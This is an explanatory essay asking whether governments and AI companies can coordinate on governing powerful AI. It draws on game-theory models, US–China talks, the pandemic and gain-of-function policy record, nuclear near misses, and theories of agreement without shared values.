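# Can human societies coordinate on governing powerful AI, given their record on political conflict?

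## What coordinating on AI would require

Coordinating on powerful AI means that the governments and companies able to build the most capable systems adjust what they do to avoid outcomes none of them wants, such as weapons made with AI's help, a war set off by a race for AI, or the loss of human control over AI. Several companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as the ablest people. Superintelligence, which would far surpass them, may follow soon after. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls the political side of AI risk the coordination problem. He argues that if people solved it perfectly, they would not strictly need to solve the technical problem of controlling such systems, since everyone could refrain from any experiment that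 carried a real risk.

A sceptic will doubt that governments would agree on rules for AI when each hopes the technology will make it richer and stronger. Nations have fought over the same land for generations, and many of those disputes remain unresolved despite mediators, summits and the United Nations.

The question combines agreeing on values, settling a conflict and keeping a common rule, which require different things. To agree on values, the parties would have to want the same kind of world. To settle a conflict, parties that wanted incompatible outcomes would have to accept the same one, such as a single border through land that both claim. Keeping a common rule requires less, because each party only has to do, or not do, a particular thing, for whatever reasons it has. Drivers who would disagree about religion or taxes keep to the same side of the road. In November 2024, according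 to the Los Angeles Times, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, without settling their dispute over Taiwan or coming any closer to agreement on how to govern a country.

The sceptic could still be right, because a long conflict leaves mistrust, and mistrust alone can stop two parties from keeping a rule that would benefit them both. Whether it does depends on what each would gain by breaking the rule.

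### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has a simple model for each of the main ways cooperation can fail. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player on the left, and the second is the payoff to the player along the top. Higher numbers are better. An *equilibrium* is a pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing only their own move.

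In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Its name comes from a later story about a prosecutor who tempts two suspects to betray each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a more everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each would prefer the other's cap to their own, but would most like to have both. We can value a player's own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

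| | Rose gives her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives his cap** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps his cap** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Bill therefore does better by keeping whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. Reassurance doesn't help, because Bill would keep his cap even if he were certain of getting hers. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine worth more than 1 for keeping. Repetition would also work if the two had caps to swap every week with no last week in sight. If each responded to a single refusal by refusing ever after, swapping would be worthwhile as long as each valued next week's exchange at least half as much as this week's. Repetition may help less with AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon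 (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the arrival of AGI is a one-time event, after which there may be no next round in which to punish anybody.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
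| **Hunter hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, a hunter has no reason to desert a partner who is sure to stay, so hunting the stag together is an equilibrium. Hunting hare separately is also an equilibrium, and a hunter who doubts his partner will choose it. With these payoffs, the stag is worth the risk only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that his partner will stay. The hunters therefore need more confidence in each other, and anything that makes their conduct visible will help, such as talk, a record of kept promises or inspection. An observer who sees only that both sides are defecting cannot tell which of these two games they are playing, because greed and fear both lead to defection.

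The bargaining problem arises when both sides gain from a deal but disagree over which deal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops and would still rather be together than apart. In numbers, it might look like this:

| | Friend goes to shop A | Friend goes to shop B |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to shop A (your favourite)** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
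| **You go to shop B (your friend's favourite)** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either shop is an equilibrium, since neither friend wants to leave once both are there. But if each holds out for the shop he prefers, they end up drinking coffee alone. They need some way of choosing, such as taking turns, a payment from the one who gets his way, or a suggestion from a third person that both can accept without losing face. The political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues that in almost every attempt at international cooperation, states have to settle this kind of bargaining problem before they can worry about cheating. He also argues that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time find an agreement easier to enforce, but have more reason to hold out for good terms because they will have to live with them.

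Real disputes usually contain more than one of these games, even between the same two enemies. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If building the bomb lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that has it alone can take 2 from its rival, then each side should build whatever the other does, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both sides have bombs that can survive an attack, deciding whether to strike is a stag hunt. If the other side holds back, striking brings retaliation and a payoff of −2, against 0 for holding back too. If the other side is going to strike anyway, striking too is slightly better than holding back (−4 against −5). The same two governments are just as hostile in both cases, but in the first they would be agreeing not to build the bomb, and in the second not to strike.

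### From a hotline to a halt

AI governance could mean anything from a telephone hotline to a worldwide halt, so there is little point in asking which single game describes it. The table lists measures from weakest to strongest. Matching each measure to a game is a matter of judgement, and the matches for the last two are disputed.

| Measure | Who would have to agree | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
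| Incident hotline | Two governments, the United States and China | Stag hunt, with little to lose |
| Shared testing standards | A few companies and the governments that oversee them | Bargaining problem |
| Ban on a particular use | Every state able to put AI to that use | Stag hunt if the use endangers the user, otherwise prisoner's dilemma |
| Limits on training | The leading companies, both governments, chip-producing states | Bargaining problem over the level, then prisoner's dilemma |
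| A halt | The same parties at first, in time nearly everyone | Stag hunt if all fear the result, otherwise prisoner's dilemma |

A hotline exposes little that either side could steal, and the main doubt is whether the other side will answer and tell the truth. Even so, the United States and China have found it hard to set one up. Sources who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, the American restrictions on what technology China may buy. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. By May 2026, officials were again exploring an emergency channel.

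AI companies could all gain from a common standard for testing what a system can do, but each would prefer tests that flatter its own products and reveal the least about its methods. Existing tests are also poor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

Some bans on particular uses of AI would be harder to sustain than others. A machine that could launch missiles by mistake endangers its owner, which is why the 2024 accord on nuclear command looks like a stag hunt. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a ban. The Soviet Union set a precedent for automating launch decisions with its "dead hand" system, and a weaker state that feels it is losing ground might want a similar one. States would be more tempted to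 cheat where a forbidden use brings an advantage and little danger to the user. A ban on military uses would also require a way to distinguish them from civilian ones. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes arguments that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI for similar reasons, and a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

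A limit on training might cap the computing power that anyone may use on a single system. The parties would first have to agree on where to set the cap, and one that freezes current positions favors whoever is ahead. Whoever is behind can bargain too. The Los Angeles Times suggests that talks could follow a familiar pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions. Once the cap was in place, each party would be tempted to go slightly over it to gain an edge at little extra danger. Secrecy would increase that temptation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies and finds that the longer a firm can hide what it has built, the larger the lead it can gain before its rival responds, and the more attractive it becomes to stop cooperating.

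A halt would be far harder to negotiate, but the temptation to break it might be weaker, because whoever breaks it risks the catastrophe itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may well be true, but stopping alone is a bad move in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the objection does not show which game the United States and China are in. The games differ in whether a player would want to continue if it were sure the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025),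 in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a state that understood the danger would not want to continue, and they class the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

All of the tables give the two players equivalent positions, so none covers a case that Roussel and colleagues describe. In it, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the laggard continues because it sees its one chance to overtake. Assurance would not help the leader, which would instead have to make pausing worthwhile for the laggard.

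### How many would have to take part

Only a few parties matter at the start for the stronger measures. The Los Angeles Times counted OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American contenders for AGI in May 2026. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the paper that investors valued OpenAI at close to $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. The heads of China's top laboratories have complained openly of a shortage of compute. Roussel and colleagues model the contest with two states because they think computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. Very few firms help supply the most advanced chips, which Bengio sees as a possible means of control for governments. This concentration is also why chip-producing states such as Taiwan and South Korea would need to be party to any limit on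 training.

An agreement may need only a few parties, but those parties may not be willing to sign. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, judged enforceable agreements politically untenable for both powers, because the United States preferred to shield its industry from regulation and China could not accept outside inspectors with access to the inner workings of its models. The number of parties needed would also grow. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying the performance of American systems on an industrial scale and at a fraction of the cost. If that is possible, a rule that binds only today's leaders will not stop others from catching up. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that shared risks could lead rivals to cooperate in preventing the spread of the technology, but the countries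 kept out would want something in return. Bengio expects that they would sign only if they had a share in the benefits and a promise that nobody would use AI to dominate them. A single holdout can matter a great deal. The philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn attention to dilemmas, such as universal disarmament, in which one defector leaves everyone else worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

People who accept all of this still disagree about the prospects. Some hold that humanity's long failure to settle its political conflicts is the best available guide to how it will handle AI. Others answer that a danger common to all parties is easier to agree on than territory or religion, because nobody has to give up a value to avoid it. A third group thinks values matter little and blames rivalry, because governments that would gladly stop together are afraid to stop first. They disagree about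 whether the record of political conflict applies to a technical danger, whether enemies can cooperate while they remain enemies, whether anyone could check compliance with a rule about software, and whether the governments that matter see the danger as one they share.

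## The case that humanity's record bodes ill

The sceptics infer what societies will do about AI from what they have done before. Their argument comes in several versions, but all of them have roughly this structure:

1. Societies have repeatedly failed to settle conflicts or contain dangers together, even when failure cost them dearly.
2. Restraining powerful AI would be at least as hard as the tasks at which they failed.
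3. Societies that fail at one task will probably fail at another that is at least as hard, unless something important has changed.
4. Nothing of that kind is likely to change before AI becomes dangerous.
5. Therefore, societies will probably not restrain powerful AI in time.

Each version of the argument uses a different record of failure as its first premise. A record that is easy to prove may make the second premise hard to believe.

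The most familiar version of this case is that people whose values conflict, and who cannot settle their old disputes over land, are unlikely to agree on who should control a technology that could reshape every society at once. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), makes a careful form of this argument. It argues that governing a shared problem depends on the ability to establish facts and resolve disputes about evidence, that shared values make this easier, and that both the ability and the shared values are in decline. Trust in media, government and science has fallen across democracies, and nations increasingly hold divergent values and live in "incompatible information environments". Governments that assess a risk differently will not get as far as a treaty, and if they did, they would dispute every alleged breach.

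Most of this concerns facts, though, and little of it concerns values. Governments with opposed ideas of the good society can still accept the same test result, and even close allies will not agree on a rule if one of them thinks the danger is imaginary. The paper also gives an example of cooperation without common values. "Pax Silica", an American-led grouping, presents itself as a partnership based on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that such a bargain may eventually support a stronger coalition than shared values did, although they call the transition uncertain.

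The record of unsettled conflicts only weakly supports the second premise, because keeping a common rule can require less of the parties than settling a conflict does. The sceptic has stronger evidence in failures that look more like AI, where everyone shared the danger and societies still did not act.

### A pandemic as a practice run

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, sees the COVID-19 pandemic as a bad sign for AI governance. Writing as So8res (2022) in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he recalls his advice in early 2021 to people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on catastrophic risks. He told them to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risk, because it was a practice run for AI.

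Soares's test was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The pandemic had given governments a warning shot, killing tens of millions of people and costing trillions of dollars. Opposition to restrictions was also weak. The public often pays for these laboratories, and Soares describes the interests behind the research as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Yet by October 2022, he wrote, campaigners against the research had been able to do "approximately nothing". One commenter added that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better plan. By comparison, AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

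Soares concludes that if governments cannot manage the easy case after a disaster, they will not manage the hard one. Anyone who expects an AI accident to change governments' minds has to explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, gave what he called the only viable counterargument he had heard. Governments are large, diverse and strange, so one can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even if the first is objectively harder, and COVID is a single example. He himself suggested only perhaps a 10 per cent chance that governments could be brought to behave sanely about AI. He also acknowledged that his reply would be much more convincing if somebody could point to governments handling a problem harder than COVID.

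Other commenters offered some:

- Y2K, the fault that threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000, which programmers corrected in advance.
- The Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War.
- The tracking of asteroids that might hit the Earth.
- The slow spread of nuclear weapons, which a commenter called Mau thought much harder to achieve than a ban on gain-of-function research, because states want nuclear weapons far more than they want risky virology.

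The last example weakens Soares's inference the most. If Mau is right, governments succeeded at a harder task and failed at an easier one, so the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to whether they will manage it. LawrenceC, another commenter, agreed that non-proliferation was probably harder, but pointed out that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and could pressure smaller states that depended on them for protection. Nobody can put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

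A defender of Soares answered that the counterexamples set the bar too low. In Soares's view, AI is a harder problem than Y2K, asteroids or nuclear weapons, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. COVID tested whether outside advisers could get a government to do that, and they did not even get one to match the response to Y2K. The defender quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, who said that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, do not produce more and more gold as you turn them up, until at some unknown setting they ignite the atmosphere.

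The answer is fair, but it makes the pandemic much less important to the argument. If governing AI is harder than anything governments have ever done, there is reason to be pessimistic whatever happened with COVID. The defender more or less concedes this by calling the claim overdetermined.

Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into past bans and found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", such as chemical weapons and human cloning. This suggests that AI would be hard to ban, since a great many people want it. It also makes the gain-of-function case puzzling, because that research continued even though hardly anyone wanted it. Perhaps too few people were asking for a ban. Soares mentions, with some sympathy, the idea that a policy's chances depend on how senior the officials who favour it are, and that his allies were too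 junior in 2021.

The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah thought Soares was looking at the wrong audience, because they had mainly hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies, with or without new laws. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warning shots would lead to a good future if doom were otherwise on its way. He gave 75 per cent to a warning shot occurring, 50 per cent to the safety community having a good plan ready, 35 per cent to its having the influence to carry the plan out, and 5 per cent to the plan then being enough. The product is about 0.66 per cent, which Lifland thought high for a single way of reducing the risk. The last figure lowers the result the most, and he called it a gut-level guess about AI; it is not based on the pandemic.

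### What became of gain-of-function research

One reader asked Soares in 2022 whether his estimate would change if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The American government took nearly four years to do so. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, and in June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued instructions to end or suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its deadline for the permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told the magazine there was no practical reason for the delay.

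The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, six and a half years after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an emergency. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy prohibits federal support for work on a biological agent or toxin if the work could significantly harm society and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to defeat vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Work with only the potential for such an outcome may go ahead after a risk assessment and outside review. Agencies had 90 days to set up an independent review board and 120 to publish guidance. Research that the NIH had already paused was to stay paused until the new arrangements were ready.

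The policy has substance. Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function research, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it covers experiments like those that adapted bird flu into a potential human pathogen, as well as the resurrection of the 1918 influenza virus. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from further grants for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But some experts think the policy goes too far and fear it will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, Infection Control Today reported in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Their objection complicates Soares's view that any sane government would adopt such a ban at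 once.

"Approximately nothing" is therefore no longer true of the United States, but Soares's test was whether the world could coordinate on a ban, and it has not. The policy declares that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", yet its main instrument is the withdrawal of American federal money. The administration has only called on other governments to adopt similar restrictions, as MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) reports.

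International cooperation has also achieved little since the pandemic. In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly. The agreement left the rules for sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines and drugs developed from them, to an annex that governments still had to negotiate. No state could sign the agreement until the Assembly adopted the annex. The United States was already leaving the WHO. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that the agreement's most important guidance, including on fair access to vaccines and on paying for preparedness, is missing or non-binding.

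So the first premise still holds in a narrower form. A disaster eventually led one powerful government to restrain a dangerous line of research at home, but it did not produce a common rule among countries. The American ban is weaker evidence for optimism than its absence was for pessimism, because governing AI is a harder task, and success at an easier task says much less about the harder one than failure would.

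In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) presents the ban as fulfilling a pledge he made at his confirmation hearing as director of the NIH. The virology had not changed much since 2022, but people who wanted restrictions now held the offices that could impose them. This fits the idea that seniority matters, and it suggests that a warning shot can take effect years later, when a change of government brings in people who took it seriously. A delay of six and a half years may be too long for AI, which changes from month to month.

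### Near misses and survivors

Soares relies on a visible failure, but Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, considers an apparent success in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020). Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or detonated one by accident since 1945, yet Shlegeris sees "a total mess" of near misses and reckless decisions, such as the Soviet dead hand system. Others who work on preventing human extinction conclude from the same history that humanity handles dangerous technology well. Shlegeris says they tend to put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent, while people who share his view tend to put it at 40 to 80 per cent.

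Shlegeris imagines optimists and pessimists betting against each other in 1945. He admits he might have given only a 30 per cent chance that no nuclear weapon would be fired, and so would have lost that bet. But he thinks he would have won most of the others, such as one on whether somebody would build a doomsday machine. He would have given many reckless acts a 30 per cent chance where an optimist would have said 5 per cent.

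By the usual way of scoring forecasts, Shlegeris has a point. Each time a reckless act occurs, he gains on the optimist by a factor of six (30 divided by 5). The peaceful outcome favours the optimist by at most 3.3 (100 divided by 30), even if the optimist was certain of it, so two independent reckless acts would more than make up for it. However, the score supports the view that people behave recklessly, which an optimist can accept while denying that this leads to catastrophe. David Manheim also objected that Shlegeris had left out the bets he would have lost, on whether states would sign arms treaties, accept inspections or give up their weapons.

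Rohin Shah, who mostly endorsed the optimist's side of the exchange, thinks the absence of very bad failures suggests that some "filter" makes them unlikely, even if nobody can say what it is. Shlegeris had pointed out that accidental releases from state bioweapons programmes have already killed thousands of people, and saw no reason why they could not do worse. Shah thinks there could be a reason we don't know of. He agreed that the filter would look much weaker if COVID turned out to be a failure of biosecurity. He also limits his claim mainly to accidents, which nearly everyone has an interest in preventing, and does not extend it to wars, noting that the Second World War killed about 2 per cent of humanity.

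There is a further difficulty with learning from survival. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it as a failure. Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in the comments to see how much this matters. Suppose it is equally likely, to begin with, that humans are relatively competent at handling dangerous technology or relatively incompetent, and that the chances of each outcome are as follows. (Finnveden says that the numbers do not represent his beliefs.)

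| | Everyone survives | Only 5% survive | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans are competent** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Humans are less competent** | 10% | 20% | 70% |

We then observe that everyone has survived. On the ordinary way of reasoning, this is seven times as likely if humans are competent (70 per cent, against 10 per cent if they are not), so the probability that they are competent rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

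Now suppose you reason as if you were a random person among those alive after the danger, which is a version of what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Nobody is left to observe the outcome where everyone dies, and few people are left to observe the one where 5 per cent survive. If 100 worlds of competent humans start with equal populations, everyone survives in 70, and the 20 with 5 per cent survivors together hold as many people as one full world. So 70 out of every 71 living people, or 98.6 per cent, find that everyone survived. Among 100 worlds of less competent humans, 10 are full and the 20 damaged ones again hold as many people as one full world, so the share is 10 out of 11, or 90.9 per cent. A living person would expect to see an undamaged world in either case, so seeing one favours competence by only 1.08 to 1 and raises its probability from 50 to about 52 per cent.

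Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, your own existence is also evidence. If humans are competent, there are enough living people to fill 71 worlds, compared with 11 if they are not, so your existence favours competence by 71 to 11. Multiplying this by the 1.08 to 1 from seeing an undamaged world gives odds of 7 to 1 again, or 87.5 per cent.

How much evidence the decades since 1945 provide depends on which of these principles we choose. If the figure is 87.5 per cent, those decades are a good reason for confidence, and Shlegeris's stories would have to be strong evidence to outweigh them. If it is 52 per cent, the decades provide almost no evidence, and the near misses are most of what we have.

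The lower figure may overstate the problem. Finnveden himself distrusts it because it depends on counting only people alive in the present year. If you also count ten people from the past for every person alive before the danger, the same method gives about 87 per cent, and it is hard to see why the dead should be left out.

Shah objects that most past dangers were not all-or-nothing. Suppose the worst possible disaster would have killed a tenth of humanity, and keep the chances of avoiding it at 70 and 10 per cent. Nearly everyone would be alive to notice such a disaster, so its absence is evidence, and the answer is again about 87 per cent. Shlegeris conceded that a nuclear war could well have left survivors. Finnveden also reports Sandberg's claim that allowing for the effect changes the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. Survival therefore remains real evidence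 in the case of nuclear weapons. It is least reassuring for dangers that would have left almost nobody alive.

This does not make Shah fully optimistic about AI, and he does not claim that it does. He starts from a chance of about 0.1 per cent that an accident with any one powerful technology would cause human extinction, and the arguments about AI raise his estimate to roughly 10 per cent. That increase requires evidence about 100 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Reaching 50 per cent would require evidence about 1,000 times as likely, and reaching 90 per cent about 10,000 times. He objects to anecdotes of things going wrong because his 10 per cent already allows for a good deal of human failure.

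### Waiting for a crisis

Unlike Soares and Shlegeris, whose claim is about how governments and people behave, Wilkinson and colleagues make a claim about present incentives. They call binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" because of who currently holds the money, knowledge and power. Washington and Beijing each have reasons to refuse an enforceable agreement. Smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrain it. Regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them, and the companies can vastly outspend them. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while private investment in AI in the United States reportedly reached $110 billion.

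But they argue that a sufficiently damaging and visible AI failure could change this by weakening the vetoes that block an agreement and making inaction worse than coordination. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules for bank capital.

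Their other two case studies are less encouraging. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little international governance followed, because no institution had the authority or a mechanism ready. COVID-19 was far more destructive, with estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet it also led to little or no lasting international governance of similar threats.

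The size of a crisis evidently does not determine whether it leads to reform. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the financial crisis did so because it hurt all the major economies at once, its causes were well understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. During COVID, governments disputed the origin of the disease, treated expertise as partisan and competed for vaccines, while the WHO had no enforcement powers.

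An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID more than the financial crisis. Private companies hold most of the evidence about what their systems can do and have commercial reasons to withhold it. If a system built in one country harmed people in another, the victims would have someone to blame, the developer's government might prefer to deny that anything had gone wrong, and a rival might see an opportunity to catch up.

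Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim that a crisis would be enough, and most of their recommendations concern what to do beforehand. They want governments to draft agreements that they can adopt quickly, open emergency channels and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to a crisis. They cite an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, that was fully drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. Even with a treaty drafted, the plan needs a crisis that is serious enough to change minds but still allows recovery. The crises they list include losing control of an AI system, and the world might not recover from the first serious failure of that kind.

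## The case that a shared danger is easier to agree on than values

Many people who expect more from AI diplomacy think the problem differs from the conflicts sceptics compare it to. When two governments claim the same valley, each village that one gains is a village the other loses, so whatever a mediator proposes, at least one of them can hope to do better by holding out. An AI system that nobody could control would harm both governments, and neither could escape its share of the harm by shifting it to the other. They would only have to want to avoid the same outcome and each do their part.

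A shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. Enemies who fight over land also share the danger of a ruinous war, and they often fight anyway. A government can even exploit that danger by threatening to take a risk that its rival fears more than it does. But two governments that have failed to divide a valley may still be able to avoid a disaster together, because they can do so without deciding who owns the valley.

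Nate Soares is pessimistic about governments after COVID, but he relies on this argument when he discusses what might work. In 2025, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, they respond to people who wanted them to simplify their message by opposing AI art and robotic weapons too. They decline because they want support from people who disagree about drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools. If the ban were tied to other causes, everyone would have to agree on a long list of questions before they could act together. They cite the Cold War as a precedent, when East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat but treated nuclear annihilation and ideological defeat as "different in kind".

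In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), of the research group AI Impacts, points out that four of the people racing to build AI while warning of a huge and imminent risk are Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. She questions whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four of them talked and decided they wanted one. She thinks they could probably win over the other people they need and work out how to police a deal. One of those people is the leader of China, so she considers what might prevent an agreement with him. Perhaps none of the four has his phone number, or he won't talk to them. He might also be beyond reason or incentives, be willing to build AI however dangerous it was to his own country, or want nothing that they have.

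Grace is partly teasing, but anyone who calls coordination impossible should be able to name the step that would fail. Some steps could. The four might all want to pause but disagree about when, since whoever is behind when the pause starts loses the most. They answer to investors, and they cannot promise that a new company won't hire their staff and continue the work. China's leader would have to believe in the danger, or want something enough to act as if he did. None of these obstacles is a disagreement about values, which supports Grace's case, but some could still prevent a deal.

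ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, a group of researchers in Britain and China, argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that countries can make progress on AI without first "resolving decades of political tension" or agreeing on ethics, and that much of the apparent clash of values is misunderstanding. For example, Western reports often describe China's social credit system as a single score for 1.4 billion people, but scholars who have studied it find a patchwork of separate schemes. Chinese observers tend to equate the West with America, and so miss how much Europe and the United States differ on privacy. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

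ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements would remain once the misunderstandings were gone, including over the relationship between the individual and the state and how closely a country ties its civilian industry to its army. They also warn that two countries can endorse the same principles but rank them differently when they conflict, as privacy and security do. They suggest that threats to safety may be an easier place to start, because people everywhere value safety, but they do not want scholars to neglect the good that AI could do.

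### Agreement without shared reasons

Political philosophers and lawyers have long studied how people with opposed beliefs manage to live under the same rules. John Rawls called one answer an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with apparently inconsistent moral doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own doctrine. Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to human rights. Western philosophies generally give the human individual a more special place in the universe than Buddhism does, yet Taylor thinks both can support the same rights.

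The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people need to share even less. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how people in a legal dispute agree on the result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. Two judges might both rule that a town cannot ban a certain march, though one thinks free speech is sacred and the other only thinks that bans make trouble worse. The first lecture in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1996) quotes John Stuart Mill's observation that people who differ about the ultimate purpose of life often agree on "secondary ends". Avoiding a catastrophe is a clear example of such an end. A Communist official who fears that AI will weaken the party and an American pastor who thinks that only God should create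 minds could both support a limit on training.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy, but the parties it considered were two camps of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about the long-term dangers of very advanced systems. Such agreements suit cases where a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. For instance, both camps might want researchers to be more careful about publishing work that others could misuse. One camp might worry that criminals would exploit the work now, and the other that it would one day help somebody build something much worse. The paper contrasts the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for genetic engineering with the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public quarrels may have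 reduced their political influence.

Agreement is harder for governments than for researchers, because governments arm themselves against each other. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues offer the treaty banning nuclear weapons as evidence that states can reach practical agreements without a consensus on ethics. But no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so it shows only that governments with different beliefs can agree to renounce weapons that most of them did not have.

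Agreements of this kind can also be too vague to have any effect. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. A constitution needs both, and it has courts to work out what the phrases mean, but an international declaration usually has no such court. Stix and Maas warn that a carelessly drafted agreement might commit everyone to "responsible AI development" without committing anyone to a particular safety test. They think this would discourage open argument about principles and still produce no policy.

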